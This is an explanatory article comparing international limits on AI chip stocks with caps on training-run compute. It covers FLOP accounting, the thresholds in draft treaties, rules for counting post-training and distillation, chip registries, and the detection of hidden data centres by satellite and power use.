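# Limits on AI chips compared with caps on individual training runs

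## Computing power and the two kinds of limit

Limits on AI chips and caps on training runs are two proposed ways to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by international agreement. Both restrict compute, the computing power used to make and run AI systems. A *hardware stock limit* is a ceiling on the number of AI chips that manufacturers produce, that a country or company holds, or that one facility contains. A *training cap* is a ceiling on the total amount of calculation that may be used to train one AI model. Neither kind of limit is in force internationally. The evidence about them comes from draft agreements, engineering analysis, estimates of chip sales, the experience of US export controls and the history of nuclear and naval arms control, and it varies considerably in strength.

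### What AI chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. The main families are Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The calculations are mostly additions and multiplications of "floating-point" numbers, the form in which computers store fractions and decimals, and each one counts as a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A computation's size is measured in total FLOP, while the speed of a chip or facility is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it can perform each second. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* estimates that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 took 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train and the later GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, almost 10,000 times as much.

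Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In *training*, chips pass huge amounts of data through the network and adjust the weights to improve its outputs. *Post-training* is further training after this initial stage. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. A single answer uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular product gives a great many answers.

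The same chips can do all three jobs. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. The final training run of a new model may account for only a small part of the research half, since Epoch AI earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. A cap that applied only to final runs would therefore affect a fairly small part of what a leading developer does with its chips.

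### Why compute is a handle on AI

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute, and people with the skill to combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and use without depriving others, whereas chips are physical objects. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for governing AI through hardware mainly on this contrast. They argued that large-scale compute is easy to quantify, and detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity in one place. They also argued that governments can exclude people from it by withholding chips, and that very few companies supply it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) compared the number of suppliers with that for nuclear technology.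 Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three.

This argument rests mostly on the nature of the technology. The nearest thing to a test is the US policy, in force since October 2022, of restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, which suggests that a country's access to chips can be limited but not cut off completely. China has ended up with only about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, counting the chips it makes itself, according to customs-based estimates on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. But smugglers have brought in perhaps a third of China's total, on the median estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

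Sastry and colleagues accept that some specialised models, for instance in military use, could be dangerous while needing little compute. Belfield's proposals assume that progress will keep coming largely from scale. He says they would be much less compelling if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. These caveats apply to both chip limits and training caps, because both restrict compute, but the two may differ in how quickly and in what way they stop working.

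### The identity behind the comparison

The compute of a training run is the product of four factors:

**run compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time**

Peak FLOP/s is the rate on the chip's specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that rate the chips deliver, and it falls short of 100 per cent because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, or stand idle. An H100's peak is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a compact and fairly imprecise format now common in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its cost estimates on an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent. At that utilisation, 1,000 H100s deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would need about eight months to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took. With 100,000 H100s,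 the same work takes about two and a half days.

Chips and time can therefore substitute for each other. A limit on hardware stock bounds the first factor, or the first two together if it counts computing rate instead of units. It restricts how fast a party can compute, but not the total it can reach given enough time. A training cap bounds the whole product for one run, but not how many chips a party owns, how many runs it carries out, or how much inference it does. A compute threshold in an agreement can be either a total in FLOP or a speed in FLOP/s, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how states might enforce AI agreements.

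Outsiders also have to guess at utilisation and time, because these depend on how the hardware was used, whereas the number of chips and their peak rate are properties of the hardware itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, assumes that chips in active inference service work at 40 to 70 per cent, and that only 10 to 30 per cent of China's installed fleet is operating at a given moment. The author calls these rates "quite contested", and a change of one percentage point in the fleet-wide rate shifts his estimate of China's stock by the equivalent of about 186,000 H100s.

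Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them is a poor measure of computing power. The usual remedy is to count in *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate in 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, since real performance can diverge from the specification. The divergence is already large for inference, which depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Owners could therefore keep increasing their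 inference capacity without exceeding a treaty ceiling set in H100-equivalents, by replacing old chips with newer designs.

### How much compute there is

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the last quarter of 2025. Many of these were weaker than an H100, so the total in H100-equivalents is lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put it above 15 million, and Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* cites 17.1 million for early 2026 from Stanford University's annual AI Index. All of these figures are estimates based on company accounts, analysts and the press, and given the growth rate just mentioned, the true figure for late 2026 must be much higher.

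According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was that of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch estimated that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies may well have carried out larger runs since Grok 4 whose size outsiders cannot estimate.

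If all 17.1 million H100-equivalents in the stock ran at a fifth of their peak rate for a year (an assumption for illustration), they would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 400 times what it took to train Grok 4. A training cap at the level of Grok 4 would still allow all of that compute to be used, provided that no single run exceeded the cap.

### Three ways to limit hardware

A limit on *production* restricts the flow of new chips. The figures in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents shipped by the main designers in the fourth quarter of 2025. If an agreement had frozen production at that rate, the next year would still have added 18 million, enough to double the world stock. A complete halt would stop the growth, but existing chips would stay in service for several years. The effect of a limit also depends on whether it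 counts units or computing rate. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Google's supplier Broadcom raised its TPU shipments by about 65 per cent in units but by 100 per cent in computing rate, because the newer chips were more powerful.

A limit on a *stockpile* restricts the total chips that one party holds at a given time, but not how the party uses them. On Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If an agreement had frozen its stockpile at that level, and OpenAI had been able to use every chip to train one model at half of peak rate, it could have matched Grok 4's training compute in under four days and exceeded it about a hundredfold in a year. No company would run its business that way, but a stockpile limit alone would not prevent it.

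A *facility* limit caps the number of chips in one place. The industry is instead building larger sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The 86 sites listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. A facility limit would break up such sites, or bring them under inspection if it applied only outside monitored data centres. It would not reduce the number of chips in the world, and its effect on training depends on how well separate sites can work together on one model.

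A training cap requires a definition of "one run" but not a count of chips. Post-training complicates that definition, because a developer could train a model to just below the cap and then give it months of reinforcement learning. This would break the agreement only if the text counts the later compute toward the same total.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| Production | New chips per year | Use of the existing stock; growth of the stock, unless production falls to the rate at which chips wear out |
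| Stockpile | Chips that one party holds | Length of a run; share of the stock in one run; split between training and inference |
| Facility | Chips in one place | Number of facilities; length of a run; joint work across sites |
| Training cap | Total FLOP in one run | Number of chips; number of runs; all inference |

### Legal thresholds are not caps

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 already set thresholds in FLOP, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ respectively. A developer whose model passes a threshold must meet additional requirements on matters such as safety documentation and incident reporting, but neither threshold caps the size of a training run. Both laws permit a run the size of Grok 4's, which exceeds both thresholds.

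Belfield explains that legislators would prefer to regulate models by what they can do, but this is often unknown until training is over. Developers can estimate compute beforehand, so officials use it as a proxy to decide where to look. A law can also attach stricter requirements to the same threshold. Belfield suggests that advance notice of large runs might in time become a requirement for approval. A regulator could then stop a run by withholding approval. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

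### Criteria of comparison

This comparison covers how other parties could verify each limit, how a party could evade it, and the breakout time, which is the time a party would need to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to abandon the agreement. It also covers whether each limit would still be effective when better algorithms get more out of the same compute, and when developers use more of their compute for post-training and inference. The remaining criteria are whom each limit would burden, including people who use AI for ordinary purposes, and how far it relies on a handful of companies continuing to make nearly all the chips.

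## What the draft agreements would limit and how they count it

Four published proposals, all by researchers and campaigners rather than governments, put figures on the compute an international agreement would restrict. The strictest is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025), an essay against building superhuman AI, propose much higher limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training runs above a chosen size.

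| Draft | Ban on training runs above | Other numerical bans | Monitoring, registration or licensing from | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Optional annual limits |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | Computing speed above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | No cap |
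| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Inference above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | No cap |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | None | Not specified | Quotas |

The entries for Miotti and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the thresholds in all four drafts. They list 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict ban in the Pause Button paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, but the paper itself is less definite. It cites 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as figures from regulatory proposals, where crossing them would bring closer scrutiny. President Biden's executive order on AI also used 10²⁰ FLOP/s. According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the order imposed reporting duties on data centres of that speed with fast internal links. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, applies to the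 rate of computation when a model runs, not to the cluster that trains it.

None of these figures is a limit on chip production or on a country's total stock of chips. Scher and colleagues would let an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, limit annual production to replacement and "modest expansion", but they don't suggest a number. The drafts are therefore much more specific about training runs and clusters than about how many chips the world or any country should have.

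### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

The drafts would stop AI development at different points. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They set theirs slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

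A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the estimate for Grok 4, so it would have permitted every model whose training compute is publicly known. But if training compute kept growing at its earlier pace after Grok 4, the largest runs passed 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025. Aguirre's proposed agency could lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety.

Scher and colleagues also set their training cap to fit their hardware rule. They calculate that 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small unmonitored clusters could therefore reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² but would struggle to reach the ban at 10²⁴. If the ban were at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same two-year margin would allow unmonitored clusters of about 16,000 H100s.

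The same compute thresholds can be more or less strict depending on the approval procedure. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same thresholds but allows a run to go ahead if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time within 30 days.

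### What counts as one training run

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that adjusts a model's parameters, including its weights. The definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, in which a model learns by competing against itself. Their separate limit on post-training is mainly for existing models. Many of these have publicly available weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could stop large modifications. However, the limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

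The EU's AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, without settling in detail what that includes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, proposes counting all computation that directly contributes to the final model's weights, as well as computation that produces training material tied to the model's current state. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, for example, produced its training material by playing practice games. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate each move and only 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it, so a rule that counted only the learning step would have recorded about 0.2 per cent of the compute.

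Aguirre's appendixes use a much broader count, which includes all computations that could have affected the model, including those used to prepare its data. If another AI system produced some of the data, the count also includes that system's training. It continues back through earlier systems until it reaches material that a human has significantly changed.

The two methods differ most over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Aguirre would add the whole training compute of the "teacher" model to that of the "student". Erben and colleagues would count only the computation the teacher performs for that student. They would exclude ordinary synthetic data (text or other material that AI systems generate), because developers can reuse it for many models and auditors cannot easily tell which system produced it. That exclusion conflicts with the preamble to the AI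 Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Distillation could become an important loophole under a low cap, because existing large models would remain available as teachers. The treaty by Scher and colleagues does not count a teacher's compute toward its student's total. To address this, it would limit runs above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved techniques, and the treaty's technical body could leave distillation off that list. Aguirre's rule would close the loophole, but combined with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it would forbid even a tiny model distilled from a GPT-4-sized one.

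Merged models raise a similar difficulty. When developers combine several specialised versions of one model, Erben and colleagues would count the shared base once and add the compute spent on each version. But when developers build a larger model from existing ones, with different parts handling different inputs, the same method would count only the component that took the most compute. Ten components of 9 × 10²³ FLOP each would then count as 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which omits 90 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute in this way but know of no evidence that it would become common.

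Neither method counts abandoned experiments. Erben and colleagues regard them as contributions to general knowledge rather than to one model, and Aguirre exempts trials that people discard on their own judgment. The exemption is large because experiments can take most of a developer's research compute. Scher and colleagues would count some of this compute, since their definition of a run includes large automated searches for the best training settings.

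### A capped run with ten rounds of post-training

Suppose an agreement caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer trains a new model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then runs ten rounds of reinforcement learning on it at 9 × 10²² FLOP each. A teacher model, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about as much as GPT-4, used another 10²³ FLOP to generate synthetic data. Abandoned experiments used 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is 2.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

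| Counting rule | Compute counted | Result under the cap | Share of total omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run separately (Scher and colleagues) | At most 9 × 10²³ FLOP | Allowed | 96% |
| All work on the final model (Erben and colleagues) | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Over the cap | 92% |
| Full history (Keep the Future Human) | 2.19 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Over the cap | 2% |

The percentages depend mostly on the teacher model. Counting all of the teacher's compute towards one student is arguably too harsh, since the same teacher can serve hundreds of students. The gap between the first two rules is harder to defend, because the model has received twice as much training as the per-run rule counts.

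Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would still have to approve each of the ten rounds, and could refuse, because each exceeds 10²² FLOP. But the developer could avoid this by doing a hundred rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, which add up to the same amount and require neither a report nor approval. Each round would take two and a half hours on 1,000 H100s at half of peak rate. Inspectors might argue that a hundred consecutive rounds are one process, but the definition does not specify this. A rule that adds up all training on the same model, including its earlier versions, would close this gap.

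Measurement errors are small by comparison. Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model. The model-based estimate is roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total. If a cap excluded that 20 per cent, a developer could exceed it by up to a quarter. Such errors matter little for a threshold that triggers paperwork, but developers under a binding cap would have reason to exploit them.

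### What counts as a chip

Limits on hardware need definitions too. Scher and colleagues concede that no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, so their rule depends on what a group of chips can do. A group must be in a monitored facility if its owner could use it for AI and its combined capacity exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. A thousand separate groups of 16 H100-equivalents each, 16,000 in total, could therefore stay outside monitoring, provided that nobody combined them or used them for prohibited training.

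A ceiling in FLOP/s also has to specify a numerical format, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100's 16-bit rate, 989 trillion operations per second, is about half its 8-bit rate. The limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* would allow about 10,000 H100s if counted at the 16-bit rate, but about 5,000 at the 8-bit rate.

Even "H100-equivalent" has more than one meaning. Epoch AI calculates it from 8-bit performance, while Scher and colleagues use 16-bit performance. Scher and colleagues also offer *total processing performance* as an alternative measure, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 scores nearly the same in both formats because it processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A chip with special circuits for one format would score differently in each, so an agreement would have to specify which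 format's score applies.

A large model must fit into the memory of the chips that run or train it, so the treaty by Scher and colleagues also counts memory. Any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, needs monitoring even if it is slower than 16 H100s. Chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory would need monitoring in groups of nine or more, instead of 17 or more. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest looking at memory speed and the links between chips, but only as secondary checks, because they consider these measures too complex and variable to trigger a pause.

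If an agreement let a party hold 100,000 chips, the party could replace 100,000 H100s with the same number of Google's TPUv7s, which are about 2.3 times as fast. It would stay within the limit while its capacity rose to about 230,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would allow only about 43,000 TPUv7s.

That ceiling would hold peak speed constant, but not necessarily useful output. Epoch AI's growth rates amount to about 77 per cent more inference capacity per H100-equivalent in a year, and a party whose replacement chips improved that much would stay within the limit. Owners can also get more from hardware by arranging it differently. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an Nvidia system that assigns the memory-intensive and compute-intensive parts of inference to different chips, which raises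 utilisation considerably without changing the peak rate.

Scher and colleagues would count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as functional until inspectors certify their destruction. This makes the count higher than the capacity actually in use, but it prevents a party from building up a reserve by declaring working chips obsolete and storing them. Idle chips count in full under any limit on stock, but not under a training cap or Aguirre's limit on inference, because both apply only to computation that takes place.

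### The dispute over FLOP as a proxy

Even a perfect count would not show directly how dangerous a model is. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, raised this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict what models can do at a given scale. Heim and Koessler took the opposing view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), arguing that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Under their approach, regulators use compute as an initial filter and then examine the models it picks out.

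This is a good defence of reporting thresholds, where a false alarm means some extra paperwork for a developer and a closer look can correct it. It is a weaker defence of a cap, because a cap set at the wrong number stops harmless models above it from being built and may leave dangerous ones below it legal. Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use broader tests to adjust the threshold over time.

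These replies explain why a ban needs a measure available in advance, but they do not justify any particular number. The treaty by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for this by letting its technical body permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, and pause a monitored run below the cap if the model shows worrying abilities.

Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, have since made a more cautious case for compute. They report that larger training runs still fairly reliably improve text prediction, but that compute predicts performance on individual tasks poorly. In one experiment, fine-tuning a small model with about 2 per cent of its original training compute raised its score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, though such models still seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of larger ones. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason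 through problems step by step, used about 20 per cent of its compute for post-training and got a disproportionately large improvement, but Erben and colleagues caution that this is a single case.

They still prefer compute to the alternatives, but mainly as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for this purpose, because the present one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Scher and colleagues propose a ban above a threshold a hundred times lower than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many models above that threshold are already in use, so the justification for the ban has to be the safety margin it provides against future methods.

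## Verifying how many chips exist and where they are

To verify a limit on chip stocks, inspectors have to establish how many chips each party owns when the agreement begins, record the chips that factories make afterwards, and search for undeclared chips. Finding undeclared chips is much harder than counting declared ones, which is fairly simple. A cap on training runs also depends on finding them, because monitors can't detect a run on chips they don't know about.

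Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide the enforcement of hardware-based agreements into three problems: preventing violations inside monitored facilities, bringing all new chips into those facilities, and detecting existing chips outside them. They sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings. Seven proposals include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chips from production onwards. But the drafts by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues offer no method for finding hidden facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this task the most likely to become impossible as dangerous AI needs less compute.

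### Declarations, registries and location checks

Each party would declare the models, numbers and locations of its chips when it joined the agreement. A few owners would hold most of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute.

Inspectors would then check the declarations on site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

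A site visit cannot reveal chips that a party left out of its declaration. To find those, inspectors would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and ask for an explanation of any chip that a company sold but nobody declared. However, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains that manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the final owner. Installation can then take weeks or months. The records also omit unsold inventory, and inspectors can know who owns a chip without knowing which country it is in.

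A registry would keep the initial count up to date by giving each chip an identity, recording its owner and location, and adding an entry whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped it. Inspectors could confirm the entries through repeat visits, or chips could report their own location. In the remote method that Scher and Thiergart describe, the chip, or a second processor attached to it, exchanges messages with servers in known places around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so the response time limits how far the chip can be from a server. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because network delays can also cause it.

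A secret cryptographic key identifies the chip in these exchanges. If someone extracted the key, another device could respond from the declared location while the chip was somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect chips to need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on remote checks. The advantage of remote checks is that nobody has to enter the data centre, and they may reveal only the chip's general area. They could show that a chip had left the country, but probably not that it had moved to another building in the same city.

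### Why new chips are easier to track

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it through testing, packaging and delivery to a monitored data centre. Manufacturers could also build the location mechanism into new chips, which would be easier than adding it to chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking technically sufficient for now, since governments could halt production in the worst case. Thieves might still take chips in transit, and small thefts would matter more as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

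Existing chips have already passed through assemblers, resellers and cloud companies, and nobody recorded every move. But if new chips were tracked successfully, inspectors would have to find the existing ones only once, when the agreement began.

The earlier a chip registry started, the smaller the untracked share of the stock would be. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued, chips sold since the registry began would account for about 60 per cent of all the AI compute ever sold after one year, and about 84 per cent after two. But older chips would remain untracked until they wore out or inspectors found them.

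### How much of the existing stock can be traced

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's public data to see how far chips can be traced. The data covered 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI had identified the facilities that housed about 15 per cent of all the chips.

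Many of the other owners are known. According to Epoch AI, they include CoreWeave and dozens of smaller companies that rent out AI chips, as well as research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

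These figures are given as numbers of chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) implies the same total, since it equates 1 million H100-equivalents with about 5 per cent. The unit matters because inspectors would be counting physical chips. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, on Epoch AI's figures, so a gap of 1 million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of those chips or several million older ones.

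The upper bound of a million is also less reliable than it looks. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its handling of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained. Recorded buyers also don't always keep the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Official inspectors could demand better records than outside researchers can get, but they would start with a similarly complicated set of sales and resales.

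The figure of 15 per cent for identified facilities is out of date. Epoch AI's database of data centres covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute by December 2026, according to its *Methodology*, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. An earlier dataset, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captured only 10 to 20 per cent of existing AI supercomputers. These percentages measure how much a few researchers have documented so far, mostly from public sources. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States. A government searching everywhere with its own satellites and informants should find considerably more.

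### Detection by satellite and power use

Epoch AI's researchers usually start with a lead, such as a news report or a building permit, and then examine satellite images. They look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In one case they knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They found a large area of cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

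Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a data centre can be before such features disappear. They conclude that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 megawatts (MW), and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

| Facility | Continuous power | Typical cooling | Where similar equipment or power use is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings; cryptocurrency mines; smelters and chemical plants |
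| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial premises |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than roughly 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external feature.

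The 10 MW figure has little empirical support. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite imagery. The classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test provides no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, how the classifier worked, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. False alarms would matter a great deal in a search of an entire country, because each could require further investigation or an inspection.

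Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or intelligence agencies' methods might reveal smaller facilities. But some larger facilities appear to be hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, though it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

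Electricity records can also help locate AI data centres, which draw a high, steady load, but so do many industrial plants and cryptocurrency mines. A utility would notice a 10 MW load but couldn't tell what caused it, and a 100 kW load would not look unusual. Power records are most useful alongside images. If the utility or its government shares them, they may reveal suspicious electricity use at a building that looks ordinary from above.

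Satellites detect buildings and cooling equipment, so the threshold for detection is a level of power rather than compute, and the compute that fits under it will grow. Among the largest sites that Epoch AI lists, Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power for computing equipment, and Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 800, so converting 10 MW to 10,000 H100-equivalents is reasonable for such facilities. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that a Google site in Nebraska will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in 2026 to 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028. At the 2028 ratio, a 10 MW facility would hold almost 23,000 H100-equivalents.

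These estimates all assume the owner is not trying to hide the site. A determined state could weaken or disguise many of the signals, and Koopmanschap and Barten say we could not then rule out even hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They describe the uncertainty about concealment as large. Their analysis does not cover legal barriers to inspection or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

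*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more optimistic. MIRI is also where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. The paper argues that several detection methods used together would make it highly unlikely that an evader could hide a training operation spread across many sites. This is plausible for a large operation, which needs many chips and people, any one of which could expose it. Informants are less likely to help with a small site, since few people know about it. Neither view has been tested in practice, because no state has yet had to hide AI chips from treaty inspectors.

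### What one per cent of the stock could do

If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that would be remarkable by the standard of today's public data, but 200,000 would still be missing. If one party held them all and could use them together, they would deliver about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at half of their peak rate, enough to match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about a month.

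The chips might instead be spread across sites that cannot work together efficiently. The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach three of the proposed training caps at the same utilisation.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100-equivalents | 4 months | 3 years | 300 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
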